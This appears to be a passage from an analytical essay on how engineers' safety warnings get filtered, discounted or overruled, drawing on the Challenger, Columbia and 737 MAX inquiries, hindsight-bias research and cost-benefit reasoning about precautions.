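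Sherf and colleagues' argument implies that giving managers more power would make them listen more, while the power experiments suggest it would make them listen less. Both could be true, because Sherf and colleagues studied whether managers ask for employees' views, and See and colleagues studied what people do with advice they already have. A middle manager may avoid asking about a safety control because replacing it is someone else's decision. A chief executive can order the replacement, so lack of authority is a weak explanation for not asking, though pressure for quick results can still be strong. Sherf and colleagues' account explains why warnings stall in the middle of an organisation better than why they fail at the top.

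### From jars of coins to safety controls

Executives differ from students who have spent a few minutes remembering a moment of power. Executives have held real authority for years, which might make the effect stronger. They may also have reached their position because of their good judgement, in which case some of their confidence is justified. See and colleagues note that confident people tend to be more accurate than others, although the link is often weak and they also tend to overestimate their accuracy.

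The experiments also leave out most of what makes a warning persuasive, because an adviser in an estimation task gives a number and no reasons. If Yaniv and Kleinberger are right that people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, an engineer who brings test results should get more weight than an anonymous peer. Safety staff do try to persuade managers with reasons. Madigan, Way and Johnstone (2022), in *Differences between managers’ and safety professionals’ perceptions of upwards influence attempts*, found that the tactics safety professionals used most with managers were rational persuasion and "legitimating", which means appealing to rules or authority.

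Other differences probably mean that laboratory studies understate how much leaders discount warnings. People estimating the coins in a jar haven't promised customers a launch date or spent two years on a project. The advice they get is no more unwelcome than their own guess, whereas a warning about a control threatens plans and reputations. Role-playing experiments do include a project and pressure to finish it, but they can't show whether participants disbelieved the warning or gave in to that pressure.

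Weight of advice may also measure the wrong thing for safety. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, distinguish between revising a single best guess and revising the probabilities of different outcomes. Most research on advice has studied the best guess. If a leader correctly raises the probability that a monitor is broken from 5% to 17% after a warning, the leader's best guess is still that the monitor works. A study that recorded only this guess would find no change, just as it would for a leader who had ignored the engineer.

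## What did the Challenger, Columbia and Boeing 737 MAX inquiries find?

Unlike survey researchers, accident investigators can collect every draft of a report and question its writers and recipients under oath. Official American inquiries into the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners left unusually full records of such evidence. In all three cases, engineers had noticed a danger beforehand, and warnings failed at more than one point on the way to a decision.

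### Challenger's seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, found that hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, to seal it. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw the work.

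Engineers at Marshall had objected to the joint since 1977, when a test showed that pressure opened it slightly instead of closing it as Thiokol had predicted. One of them, Leon Ray, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also wrote two memos for his branch chief to sign, and the first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the second ring might not seal if the first one failed, and reclassified the joint as having no backup. But managers at Marshall and Thiokol kept relying on the second ring in all but the worst cases.

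Neither organisation had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it began to erode them, managers decided how much damage was acceptable. By 1984 Thiokol had calculated that the gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and had shown in a test that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, although the ring behind it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which is supposed to hold up flights until engineers solve a problem or justify flying with it. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. The officials above him did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

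Cold made the danger worse, because a booster's rings have a fraction of a second to seal and cold rubber is slow to spring back into a gap. Until Challenger's last flight, the coldest launch was in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C) and soot got past the first ring in several joints. Thiokol then squeezed rings in a test rig and measured how well they stayed in contact with a metal surface as it moved away. At 100°F the ring never lost contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

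NASA reviewed each flight at four levels, moving up from the contractor (Level IV) to Marshall (Level III), the shuttle programme's manager (Level II) and headquarters (Level I). After the cold launch, an 18-page briefing at Marshall included the finding that low temperature had made leaks more likely. By the Level I review, managers had cut it to a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. Because both versions survive, this is some of the clearest evidence of filtering in the three cases, though it doesn't show that anyone meant to hide anything.

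Headquarters did get one detailed account, in August 1985, when managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials there on every known case of damaged rings. The managers advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks. The commission judged that the history of damage was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. If the commission was right, headquarters gave the evidence too little weight, and the managers' advice encouraged it to do so.

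The warnings inside Thiokol were blunter. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, the company's leading expert on the seals, wrote to the vice-president for engineering that a failure in one of the main joints could kill people, and asked for a dedicated team. By October the team existed but was getting little help. Robert Ebeling, a manager on the booster programme, began a report about it with the word "HELP!" Ebeling believed that Thiokol should ship no more boosters until it had fixed the joint. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

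In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the problem had not been fixed. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the commission he did it "because I was asked to". On 23 January, five days before the Challenger launch, somebody marked the problem closed. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake and that it was why the final reviews did not list the launch constraint as open.

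### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, and the Rogers Commission reconstructed what happened to their warning that evening:

1. At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol raised the problem in a telephone conference. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought the company wanted a delay and suggested telling Level II. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions, and did not tell Level II.
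2. In a second conference, which began at 8:45 p.m., the engineers presented their charts. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.
3. Mulloy said the data did not support this. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation, but also that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.
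4. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other vice-presidents then agreed to launch.
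5. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol announced its new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, about the booster recovery ships. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the commission that this was a Level III matter that Level III had resolved, and that flying in the cold broke no formal launch rule. At about 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had been worried but that everyone now agreed. Aldrich, Jesse Moore (the Level I official), the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the 53°F limit.

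Filtering kept the warning from these officials, but Mulloy and Hardy heard the engineers' full argument and disputed it, which is closer to discounting. Their objections had some basis. When asked to put numbers on his fears, Boisjoly said he couldn't. Somebody also pointed out that soot had got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to show that temperature wasn't the cause.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. That night the managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had launched at a wide range of temperatures. The commission added the flights without damage. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged rings, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about once in 300 times. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis, so Mulloy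 and Hardy judged a weaker case than the data could have supported.

Why Thiokol's own managers reversed their recommendation is less clear. The commission concluded that they did it to accommodate a major customer, which would count as overruling their engineers. Mason denied that pressure from Marshall had much affected him, and pointed to tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it. Lund testified that Marshall normally made Thiokol prove the boosters were ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't prove it absolutely.

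This change in the burden of proof can lead managers to overrule a warning that everybody takes seriously. Suppose the engineers' evidence leaves a manager thinking there is a 20% chance that the seal will fail. That is ample reason to wait if flying requires proof of safety, but not if waiting requires proof that the seal will fail. By his own account, Lund went ahead without being persuaded that the engineers were wrong.

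### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely the shuttle was to fail. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) reported estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew that ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

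NASA lost Challenger on the 25th shuttle flight. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss by then was about 22%, compared with about 1 in 4,000 if the risk was 1 in 100,000. By the shuttle's retirement in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was much closer.

Engineers and managers were less neatly divided over the shuttle's main engines. Engineers at Marshall put the chance of an engine failure at about 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's management said 1 in 100,000. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, closer to management's figure than to the Marshall engineers'. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines best, but they were also judging their own company's product.

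Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. NASA may have wanted to convince the government that the shuttle was nearly perfect to keep its funding, or managers may have sincerely believed the figure, which would show an almost incredible lack of communication with their engineers. He did not say which explanation was right, and better communication would help only if managers believed the figure.

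### Diane Vaughan's account

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). According to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she spent years studying documents from before the accident and only then interviewed NASA staff, because she thought memories of such a public event would be distorted. Boisjoly and Ray helped her understand the engineering.

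Vaughan concluded that the managers followed NASA's rules and believed the joint was safe enough, rather than being "amoral calculators" who knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. She attributed their belief to the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused harm. When gas unexpectedly damaged an O-ring, engineers investigated, found an explanation and calculated that the damage would stay within a limit. After the shuttle flew and came back, the next damaged ring fell within past experience and needed less explanation. Each decision looked reasonable beside the one before, although nobody would have accepted the final situation at the start.

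Feynman had described the same habit as a kind of Russian roulette. NASA officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because gas had eroded an O-ring to only a third of the depth at which one failed in tests. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The designers meant the beam not to crack at all, so a crack means the design has failed and nobody knows how deep the next one will go.

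Vaughan also argued that structural secrecy made it hard for NASA's administrators to see the danger, although nobody meant to hide it. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, lists the causes she identified, including specialisation, technical jargon and the volume of paper. In an example from Aldrich's testimony, NASA required its projects to log every anomaly and report it to his office. By 1985 the booster project had normalised O-ring erosion and no longer counted it as an anomaly, so it did not log the damage and no report reached him.

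Vaughan and the commission differ mainly on motive. The commission blamed Marshall's tendency to keep problems to itself and Thiokol's wish to please its customer. Vaughan observed that even NASA's harshest critics, including Boisjoly, had not accused any manager of knowingly breaking safety rules and risking lives that night to meet a schedule.

Allan McDonald, one of the critics she named, later wrote a memoir that supports a less charitable view. He was Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, where he argued for a delay that night and refused to sign the recommendation to launch. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019) compares his memoir with Vaughan's book. McDonald writes that NASA was considering a second supplier for the boosters and had put off signing a large contract with Thiokol, which together could have cost the company more than a billion dollars. The review concludes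 that executives at Thiokol and NASA put business interests ahead of safety, and that this is not just hindsight, because the engineers had been worried for at least a year and had specific evidence.

Meiksins found Vaughan mostly persuasive but had two objections. The first was that managers who followed the rules may still not have acted in good faith, since people can use rules as cover. The second was that Vaughan seemed to have had limited access to events at Thiokol. It was extremely unusual for a contractor to recommend against a launch, and Thiokol's engineers did so without hard proof, which suggests that they had been more worried than the earlier documents showed.

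Testimony from Thiokol's engineers supports Meiksins. Some of the people who knew the seals best did not see the damage as normal, even after it had come to seem so in the official reviews. A commissioner asked Ebeling whether the growing tolerance of damaged rings had left him feeling distressed or even betrayed, and he said yes. In a July 1985 memo, Boisjoly described the policy of flying without fear of failure as "mistakenly accepted".

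A second official inquiry, by the House Committee on Science and Technology (1986), also disagreed with the commission. It thought the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, who had enough information to act, rather than poor communication. In effect, the commission put more blame on filtering, while the committee put more on discounting. Vaughan's theory fits Marshall's managers well, because they gave technical reasons at the time and kept to them afterwards. McDonald's explanation fits Thiokol's executives better, because they changed their minds within half an hour without any new data on cold seals.

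### Columbia's missing photographs

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the hole and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven people on board.

Shuttles had been losing foam for years. According to *Decision Making at NASA*, part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, engineers first thought this was dangerous because the shuttle's heat protection was so fragile in places that a light press of a thumbnail left a mark. But the shuttles kept coming back, and NASA came to see foam damage mainly as something to repair between flights. The part of the tank that shed the foam in 2003 had also shed foam on about 10% of the flights for which the board had visible evidence.

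This time, engineers noticed the strike the next morning, according to the board's *Decision-making during the flight*. Their film was not sharp enough to show what the strike had done to the wing, so they wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The board identified three separate requests for these images. On the second day of the flight, the head of the group that analysed launch pictures asked a shuttle manager in Florida. On the sixth, a contractor's manager asked a NASA manager in Houston, and Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the damage, emailed his engineering manager.

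Two of the managers did approach the Defense Department about getting pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about this and asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for them. She found nobody who did, though nobody had asked Rocha's team, and the request was dropped. When Rocha heard there would be no pictures, he wrote an email calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible, but did not send it. He later said he had not wanted to go over his superiors' heads.

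The board found that managers had reversed the burden of proof, as they had before Challenger's last launch. Rocha's team had to show that the damage was dangerous before it could get the pictures it needed to assess how bad the damage was. The engineers had to rely instead on a computer model calibrated with far smaller pieces of debris. Their main slide had a reassuring title, and they noted only near the bottom that the foam was well outside the range of the tests. The manager who summarised the work for Ham's team on 24 January reported no threat to the flight.

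Ham had also said on 21 January that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. If that were true, pictures would have been of little use. But the board concluded that NASA might have been able to rescue the crew by launching the shuttle Atlantis, at considerable risk, if it had recognised the damage early enough.

Most of this was filtering. Ham never heard the engineers' full case for pictures, partly because it reached her through other people and partly because Rocha kept his strongest words to himself. But she and other managers had already decided that foam was not a danger, so they probably discounted what they did hear. There is little evidence of overruling, since no document shows a manager accepting that the wing might have a hole and deciding to do nothing. The engineers shared the fault, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described both them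 and the managers as overconfident.

The board reported that normalisation of deviance had happened again. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* points out that Vaughan wrote most of the chapter that says this, so it is less independent support for her theory than it seems. But the fact that NASA had stopped treating foam loss as dangerous by 2003 does not depend on her.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

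Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS automatically pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. A committee of the House of Representatives identified five main factors, including production pressure and a "culture of concealment", according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Krisher's *Panel blasts Boeing, FAA for ‘horrific culmination’ of failures* (2020) notes that staff of the Democratic majority wrote the committee's report. Its judgements could therefore be called partisan, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own documents.

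According to AirInsight (2020), the committee concluded that Boeing had either dealt inadequately with internal concerns about MCAS or simply dismissed them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) gives several examples, and the warnings in them failed in different ways:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS acted without cause, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the staff who certified the aircraft on the regulator's behalf knew of the test, but the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did not.
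- In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design, and later told Congress that its engineers had considered the question and found that one sensor met the safety requirements.
- In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. It decided that this did not affect safety and put off the repair until 2020. By Boeing's account, its senior leaders learned of the fault only after the first crash.
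- An engineer complained in 2019 that managers had rejected a backup system for measuring airspeed, which might have detected a bad sensor, because of its cost and the extra pilot training it might require.

The first of these warnings was filtered before it reached the regulator. The second looks like discounting, because Boeing considered the question and gave a technical answer that turned out to be wrong. If Boeing's account is accurate, information about the fault in the alert was filtered before it reached senior leaders. Rejecting the backup system would count as overruling if the engineer is right about the reasons, but the engineer's complaint came after the crashes and gives only one side.

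The committee also obtained a 2016 internal survey of the Boeing employees who approved parts of the company's designs on behalf of the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees were a safety control, so Boeing had evidence of pressure on that control about two years before the first crash. The survey doesn't show that pressure changed any particular decision about MCAS.

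One warning from the factory reached Boeing's senior leaders. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 plant in Renton, near Seattle, emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that exhausted workers were rushing to finish late aircraft. He wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aeroplane, and recommended stopping the production line. The two met, but production continued. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop work over problems like these, the programme's head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. After the first crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive and then to the board.

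If Pierson remembers that reply correctly, it suggests that the programme's head overruled him, because it gives a commercial reason and does not dispute the danger. But the programme's head may also have thought that Pierson was exaggerating. It is also unclear whether the problems he warned about contributed to the crashes. Ethiopian investigators blamed the sensor failure in the second crash on electrical faults from production, while American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

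### Boeing after the crashes

In 2020 Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducted over 250 interviews. In February 2024 it reported a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff on safety culture. Many employees did not know what the company's new safety programmes required of them, and some doubted that its reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had already reorganised the unit whose staff certify aircraft for the FAA. This made retaliation harder, but the panel thought it could still happen.

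The review panel had already begun its work when the cover over an unused doorway blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight on 5 January 2024. Four bolts were missing because workers had removed the cover at the factory and nobody had recorded it. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Unlike the earlier MCAS cases, this was mainly a failure to notice the fault, because without a record of the removal, nothing prompted inspectors to check the bolts.

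Pressure on the certifying staff had not ended either. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, even though that person had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If that is true, the employee was trying to overrule a warning about a specific aircraft, seven years after the survey in which 39% reported undue pressure.

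### Which warnings failed, and how

The table sorts the main warnings by how they failed. Several have more than one label because different people received them in different forms.

| Warning | What happened | Kind of failure | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger: cold made leaks more likely (early 1985) | 18 pages became one chart without temperature | Filtered | Whether anyone left it out deliberately |
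| Challenger: do not launch below 53°F, as heard by Marshall | Managers disputed the data | Discounted | How much weight the data deserved as presented |
| The same warning, as heard by Thiokol's managers | They reversed it in half an hour | Probably overruled | Whether they had also persuaded themselves it was safe |
| The same warning, for officials above Marshall | They never heard of it | Filtered | Little |
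| Columbia: requests for pictures | Managers dropped them without asking the team | Filtered and discounted | What Ham would have done with the full case |
| 737 MAX: reliance on one sensor | Boeing judged the design acceptable | Discounted | How far up the question went |
| 737 MAX: the alert that did not work | Boeing postponed the repair | Filtered from senior leaders, by Boeing's account | Whether any of them knew earlier |
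| 737 MAX: conditions at the Renton factory | Production continued | Discounted or overruled | Whether leaders believed Pierson |

In the two shuttle cases, middle managers stopped the warnings, and the most senior officials did not know there was a decision to make. Pierson bypassed middle managers by writing to the chief executive and the board himself, but he still did not get the shutdown he wanted.

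Overruling a warning is the hardest of the three failures to establish, because managers seldom write down that they believed a warning and went ahead anyway. Lund came close to admitting this when he testified that he had gone along with the launch because he couldn't prove the booster would fail. But he described slipping into requiring that proof without noticing, rather than consciously accepting a risk.

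## When is a leader right to set a warning aside?

The inquiries into Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX all began with a disaster. Investigators who start from a disaster search the files for the warning that came true, and have little reason to collect the ones that didn't. But leaders receive both kinds, and can't tell at the time which will come true. A leader accused of ignoring a warning may fairly reply that it looked like many others, and that going ahead was reasonable given what was known.

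### The warnings that came to nothing

In the earlier example of 1,000 controls, engineers warned about 230, of which 40 were broken, and missed another ten broken controls. If leaders ignore every warning and every broken control causes an accident, investigators will examine 50 accidents and find that engineers had given a warning before 40 of them, or 80%. Only 17% of the warnings were right, but anyone who learns about warnings from accident reports sees only the 80%.

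That figure doesn't even show that the warnings predicted accidents better than chance. If engineers picked four controls in five at random and warned about those, investigators would still find a warning before 80% of accidents. To judge the warnings, investigators would also need to know how often engineers gave similar ones about sound controls. The managers who discussed Challenger's O-rings the night before the launch made a related mistake by looking only at flights with damaged rings.

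The philosopher Michael Davis thinks this kind of selection makes managers look worse than they are. In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1998), he points out that an overcautious engineer may cost a company a lot of money, or even ruin it, without causing a public scandal. He writes, "When a manager correctly overrules an engineer, nothing newsworthy happens." Chan's *The Intelligence of Stupidity* (1979) similarly argues that case studies of surprise attacks, written afterwards, contain important biases and that readers should treat their explanations with caution.

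### How knowing the outcome changes the evidence

Investigators also know the outcome, which can make the evidence look stronger than it did beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) describes three experiments on this bias with students in Israel.

In the first, students read a description of about 150 words of a historical event or a patient in therapy, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some also read a final sentence that gave one of the four as the true outcome, which was usually false. One description was of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who were not told an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for a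 Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%.

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind. The estimate rose in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. If investigators react in the same way, a leader who correctly put the chance of a fault at 17% will face investigators who think the same evidence pointed to about 30%.

Knowing the outcome also affected which facts the students thought mattered. Those who had read of a British victory gave more importance to a remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than those who had read no outcome. In the same way, an old memo can seem more important after a control has failed.

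Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, 80 students had to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, 94 students guessed how others who had not known the outcome had answered. Those who had read an outcome overshot by 8.7 points. A related study asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When they believed an event had happened, they later remembered giving it a higher chance than they had. An engineer may also sincerely remember being surer of a fault than they were.

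The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one successful repeat and two failed ones. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and only a small one (0.12) after pooling all the comparisons. The other failed repeat may be the same experiment, since it has the same design and nearly identical wording.

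Hindsight bias is a better defence against the charge of discounting a warning than against the charge of filtering one. Knowing that an accident happened distorts judgements of how much weight a warning deserved, but it doesn't change the text of a memo written in July 1985.

### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, gave the best-known account of how a true warning can get lost among others. As RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarises it, the United States was surprised by Japan's attack in December 1941 because it did not see the signals amid the noise. Signals are information that points to the coming danger, and noise is all the other information that arrives with them. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter as saying that a signal is always "crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant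 with conflicting meanings" before it. Since nothing could remove this uncertainty, Wohlstetter thought that plans had to work despite it.

Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, describes a similar problem before the Tet offensive of January 1968, when nearly 70,000 communist soldiers attacked more than 100 South Vietnamese cities and towns. American intelligence had signs of a large coordinated offensive and had named many of the places as possible targets. But the reports were fragmentary and contradictory, and there were too many for senior officials to absorb. A siege at Khe Sanh suggested the main attack would come in the north. A week before the offensive, North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, which took up much of Washington's attention.

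Noise doesn't explain everything about Tet, because the American embassy and military in Saigon also seem to have discounted evidence of the enemy's strength. They said the communists had 300,000 regulars and militia, while intelligence agencies in Washington thought the number was about 600,000. According to Kitchens, people in Saigon could not accept that the enemy was still able to recruit.

The political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reorganisation can prevent every intelligence failure, because evidence is ambiguous and reforms fade with time. He also argued that remedies such as assuming the worst or appointing a devil's advocate either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws a paradox from Betts's work: failures are inevitable even though accurate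 signals are always somewhere in the system before a major one.

Even if some failures are unavoidable, a particular leader may still have had good reason to act on a warning. Betts blamed major failures mainly on leaders' psychology rather than on analysts who missed the evidence, and wrote that those in authority "often hear but dismiss correct estimates".

Betts also repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Worried colleagues predicted war every year, and he always denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. He was right about 96% of the time, but his two errors were presumably about the world wars. Chan argued that warnings should be judged by the policies they serve as well as by their accuracy.

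### When a precaution is worth its cost

Whether to act on a warning depends on what acting would cost and what it might save. Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss of L, and the chance of that loss without it is p. On average, acting pays when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the precaution costs $10 million and the loss would be $500 million, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 2%. The loss has to include harm to people outside the company, or the threshold will be too high.

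The 17% chance that follows one warning is far above 2%. It represents an average loss of about $87 million, nearly nine times the cost of the precaution. The leader should therefore act, even though the precaution will turn out to have been unnecessary about five times in six.

Silence is harder to handle. A leader who initially puts the chance of a fault at 5% already has enough reason to act. If the leader then hears nothing and trusts every manager to pass on warnings, the estimate falls to 1.3%, which represents an average loss of $6.5 million, and the leader will not act. But if three managers each lose a fifth of the warnings, the correct figure is 3.3%, or nearly $17 million, and the leader should act. Filtering reverses the decision only when the loss is between about 30 and 77 times the cost of the precaution, but within that range a leader can weigh all the available evidence correctly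 and still choose wrongly.

The table gives the total cost for all 1,000 controls, assuming that every broken control would cause the $500 million loss and that the precaution would always prevent it.

| Policy | If every warning arrives | If three managers each pass on 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Never take the precaution | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Take it only after a warning | $7.3 billion | $15.9 billion |
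| Take it for every control | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Waiting for a warning is the best policy in a company where warnings reach the leader. If half of them are lost, waiting costs $5.9 billion more than taking the precaution everywhere. A leader who doesn't know how many warnings get through can't tell which policy is better.

### False alarms and repeated delays

The accused leader can be right if the precaution is more expensive. If stopping costs $100 million instead of $10 million, the threshold for stopping rises to 20%, and a single warning that leaves the chance at 17% does not justify it. A leader who follows this rule for all 1,000 controls will set aside 230 warnings, 40 of them true. Setting aside any of those 40 will look like negligence to investigators, although acting on all 230 would have cost $3 billion more than it saved. But a second independent warning about the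 same control raises the chance to 46%, which is enough to justify stopping.

An engineer's record of false alarms can also determine whether a leader should act on a warning. If stopping costs $50 million, the threshold for acting is 10%. The 17% chance after a warning from the engineer in the example is above that threshold, but the 7% chance after a warning from an engineer who warns about 60% of sound controls is below it.

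Delays also add up. If a launch depends on ten of these controls and engineers raise warnings on 23% of them, about 93% of launches will have at least one warning, and a company that stops for any warning will nearly always be late. If each delay costs $10 million, stopping is still worth it every time. But a customer who tolerates one delay may cancel after the fifth, and if the next delay would cost $100 million, a single warning no longer justifies stopping. A leader who launches then is accepting a 17% risk because delay has become expensive. That can be a sound decision, but the leader is still overruling the warning, and the risk is no lower than it was at the first delay.

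A false alarm can also make people less willing to believe the person who raised it. Betts writes that Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. David Elazar, the chief of staff, was wrong in May, lost credibility with his colleagues, and could not persuade them in October, when he was right. A warning may also seem wrong because it worked, if the country prepares and the enemy then calls off its attack.

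A leader can often check for a fault before deciding. Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and reliably shows whether the control is broken, so the company pays for the precaution only when it is needed. Compared with doing nothing, the inspection is worth its cost whenever the chance of a fault is above about 0.2%. By that standard, a leader should inspect even when no engineer has given a warning, and may be wrong to skip the inspection even when right not to stop. The managers who dropped the request for pictures of Columbia's wing turned down a check of this kind.

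Checking a warning takes time, and there may not be much of it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who sees signs of a coming attack and must decide whether to alert a leader now or wait to learn more. The right choice depends on how strong the signs are and how fast the crisis is developing.

### Ordinary disagreements at ten companies

Davis and colleagues wanted evidence from organisations that had not recently had a disaster, so they interviewed 60 engineers and managers at ten companies, mostly manufacturers near Chicago, for about 90 minutes each. They started from Feynman's finding that NASA's engineers and managers disagreed about the chance of an engine failure. Feynman had not found such disagreement everywhere, and thought the two groups communicated well about the shuttle's avionics. The researchers wanted to know why the disagreement arose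 in some places and not others.

They expected engineers to offer options and leave the choice to managers. Some interviewees began by describing this arrangement, but their accounts of actual decisions differed from it. Managers rarely overruled an engineer on an engineering question. When managers disagreed because of cost or schedule, they explained their reasons and tried to persuade the engineer or find a compromise. Managers and engineers both assumed that people with the same information should end up agreeing, and that if they didn't, they needed more information. One engineer said that when he and his boss could not agree, "we just go out and test". Both groups generally thought engineers should have the final say on safety. One engineer complained that his company sacrificed quality to ship products, but said he had never felt it was sacrificing safety.

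Communication between managers and engineers was worse at companies that put customers' wishes before quality. Davis classed four of the ten companies as "engineer-oriented" because they ranked quality second only to safety, and the other six as "customer-oriented". Managers at the engineer-oriented companies all said they never withheld technical information from their engineers. Some managers at the customer-oriented companies admitted that they did, and one engineer there had delayed bad news so that he could repeat a test. One manager at a customer-oriented company said engineers made things sound better than they were to keep his support, so he walked around to see for himself. Another had learned of problems too late to help because engineers had tried to fix them alone.

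Warnings also got through less well when the manager was not an engineer. At the one company with several such managers, an engineer said he had to explain things in "baby talk" and then heard his manager pass on the recommendation incorrectly. The interviews uncovered one more serious breakdown, which Davis describes as an undramatic version of what happened before Challenger's last launch.

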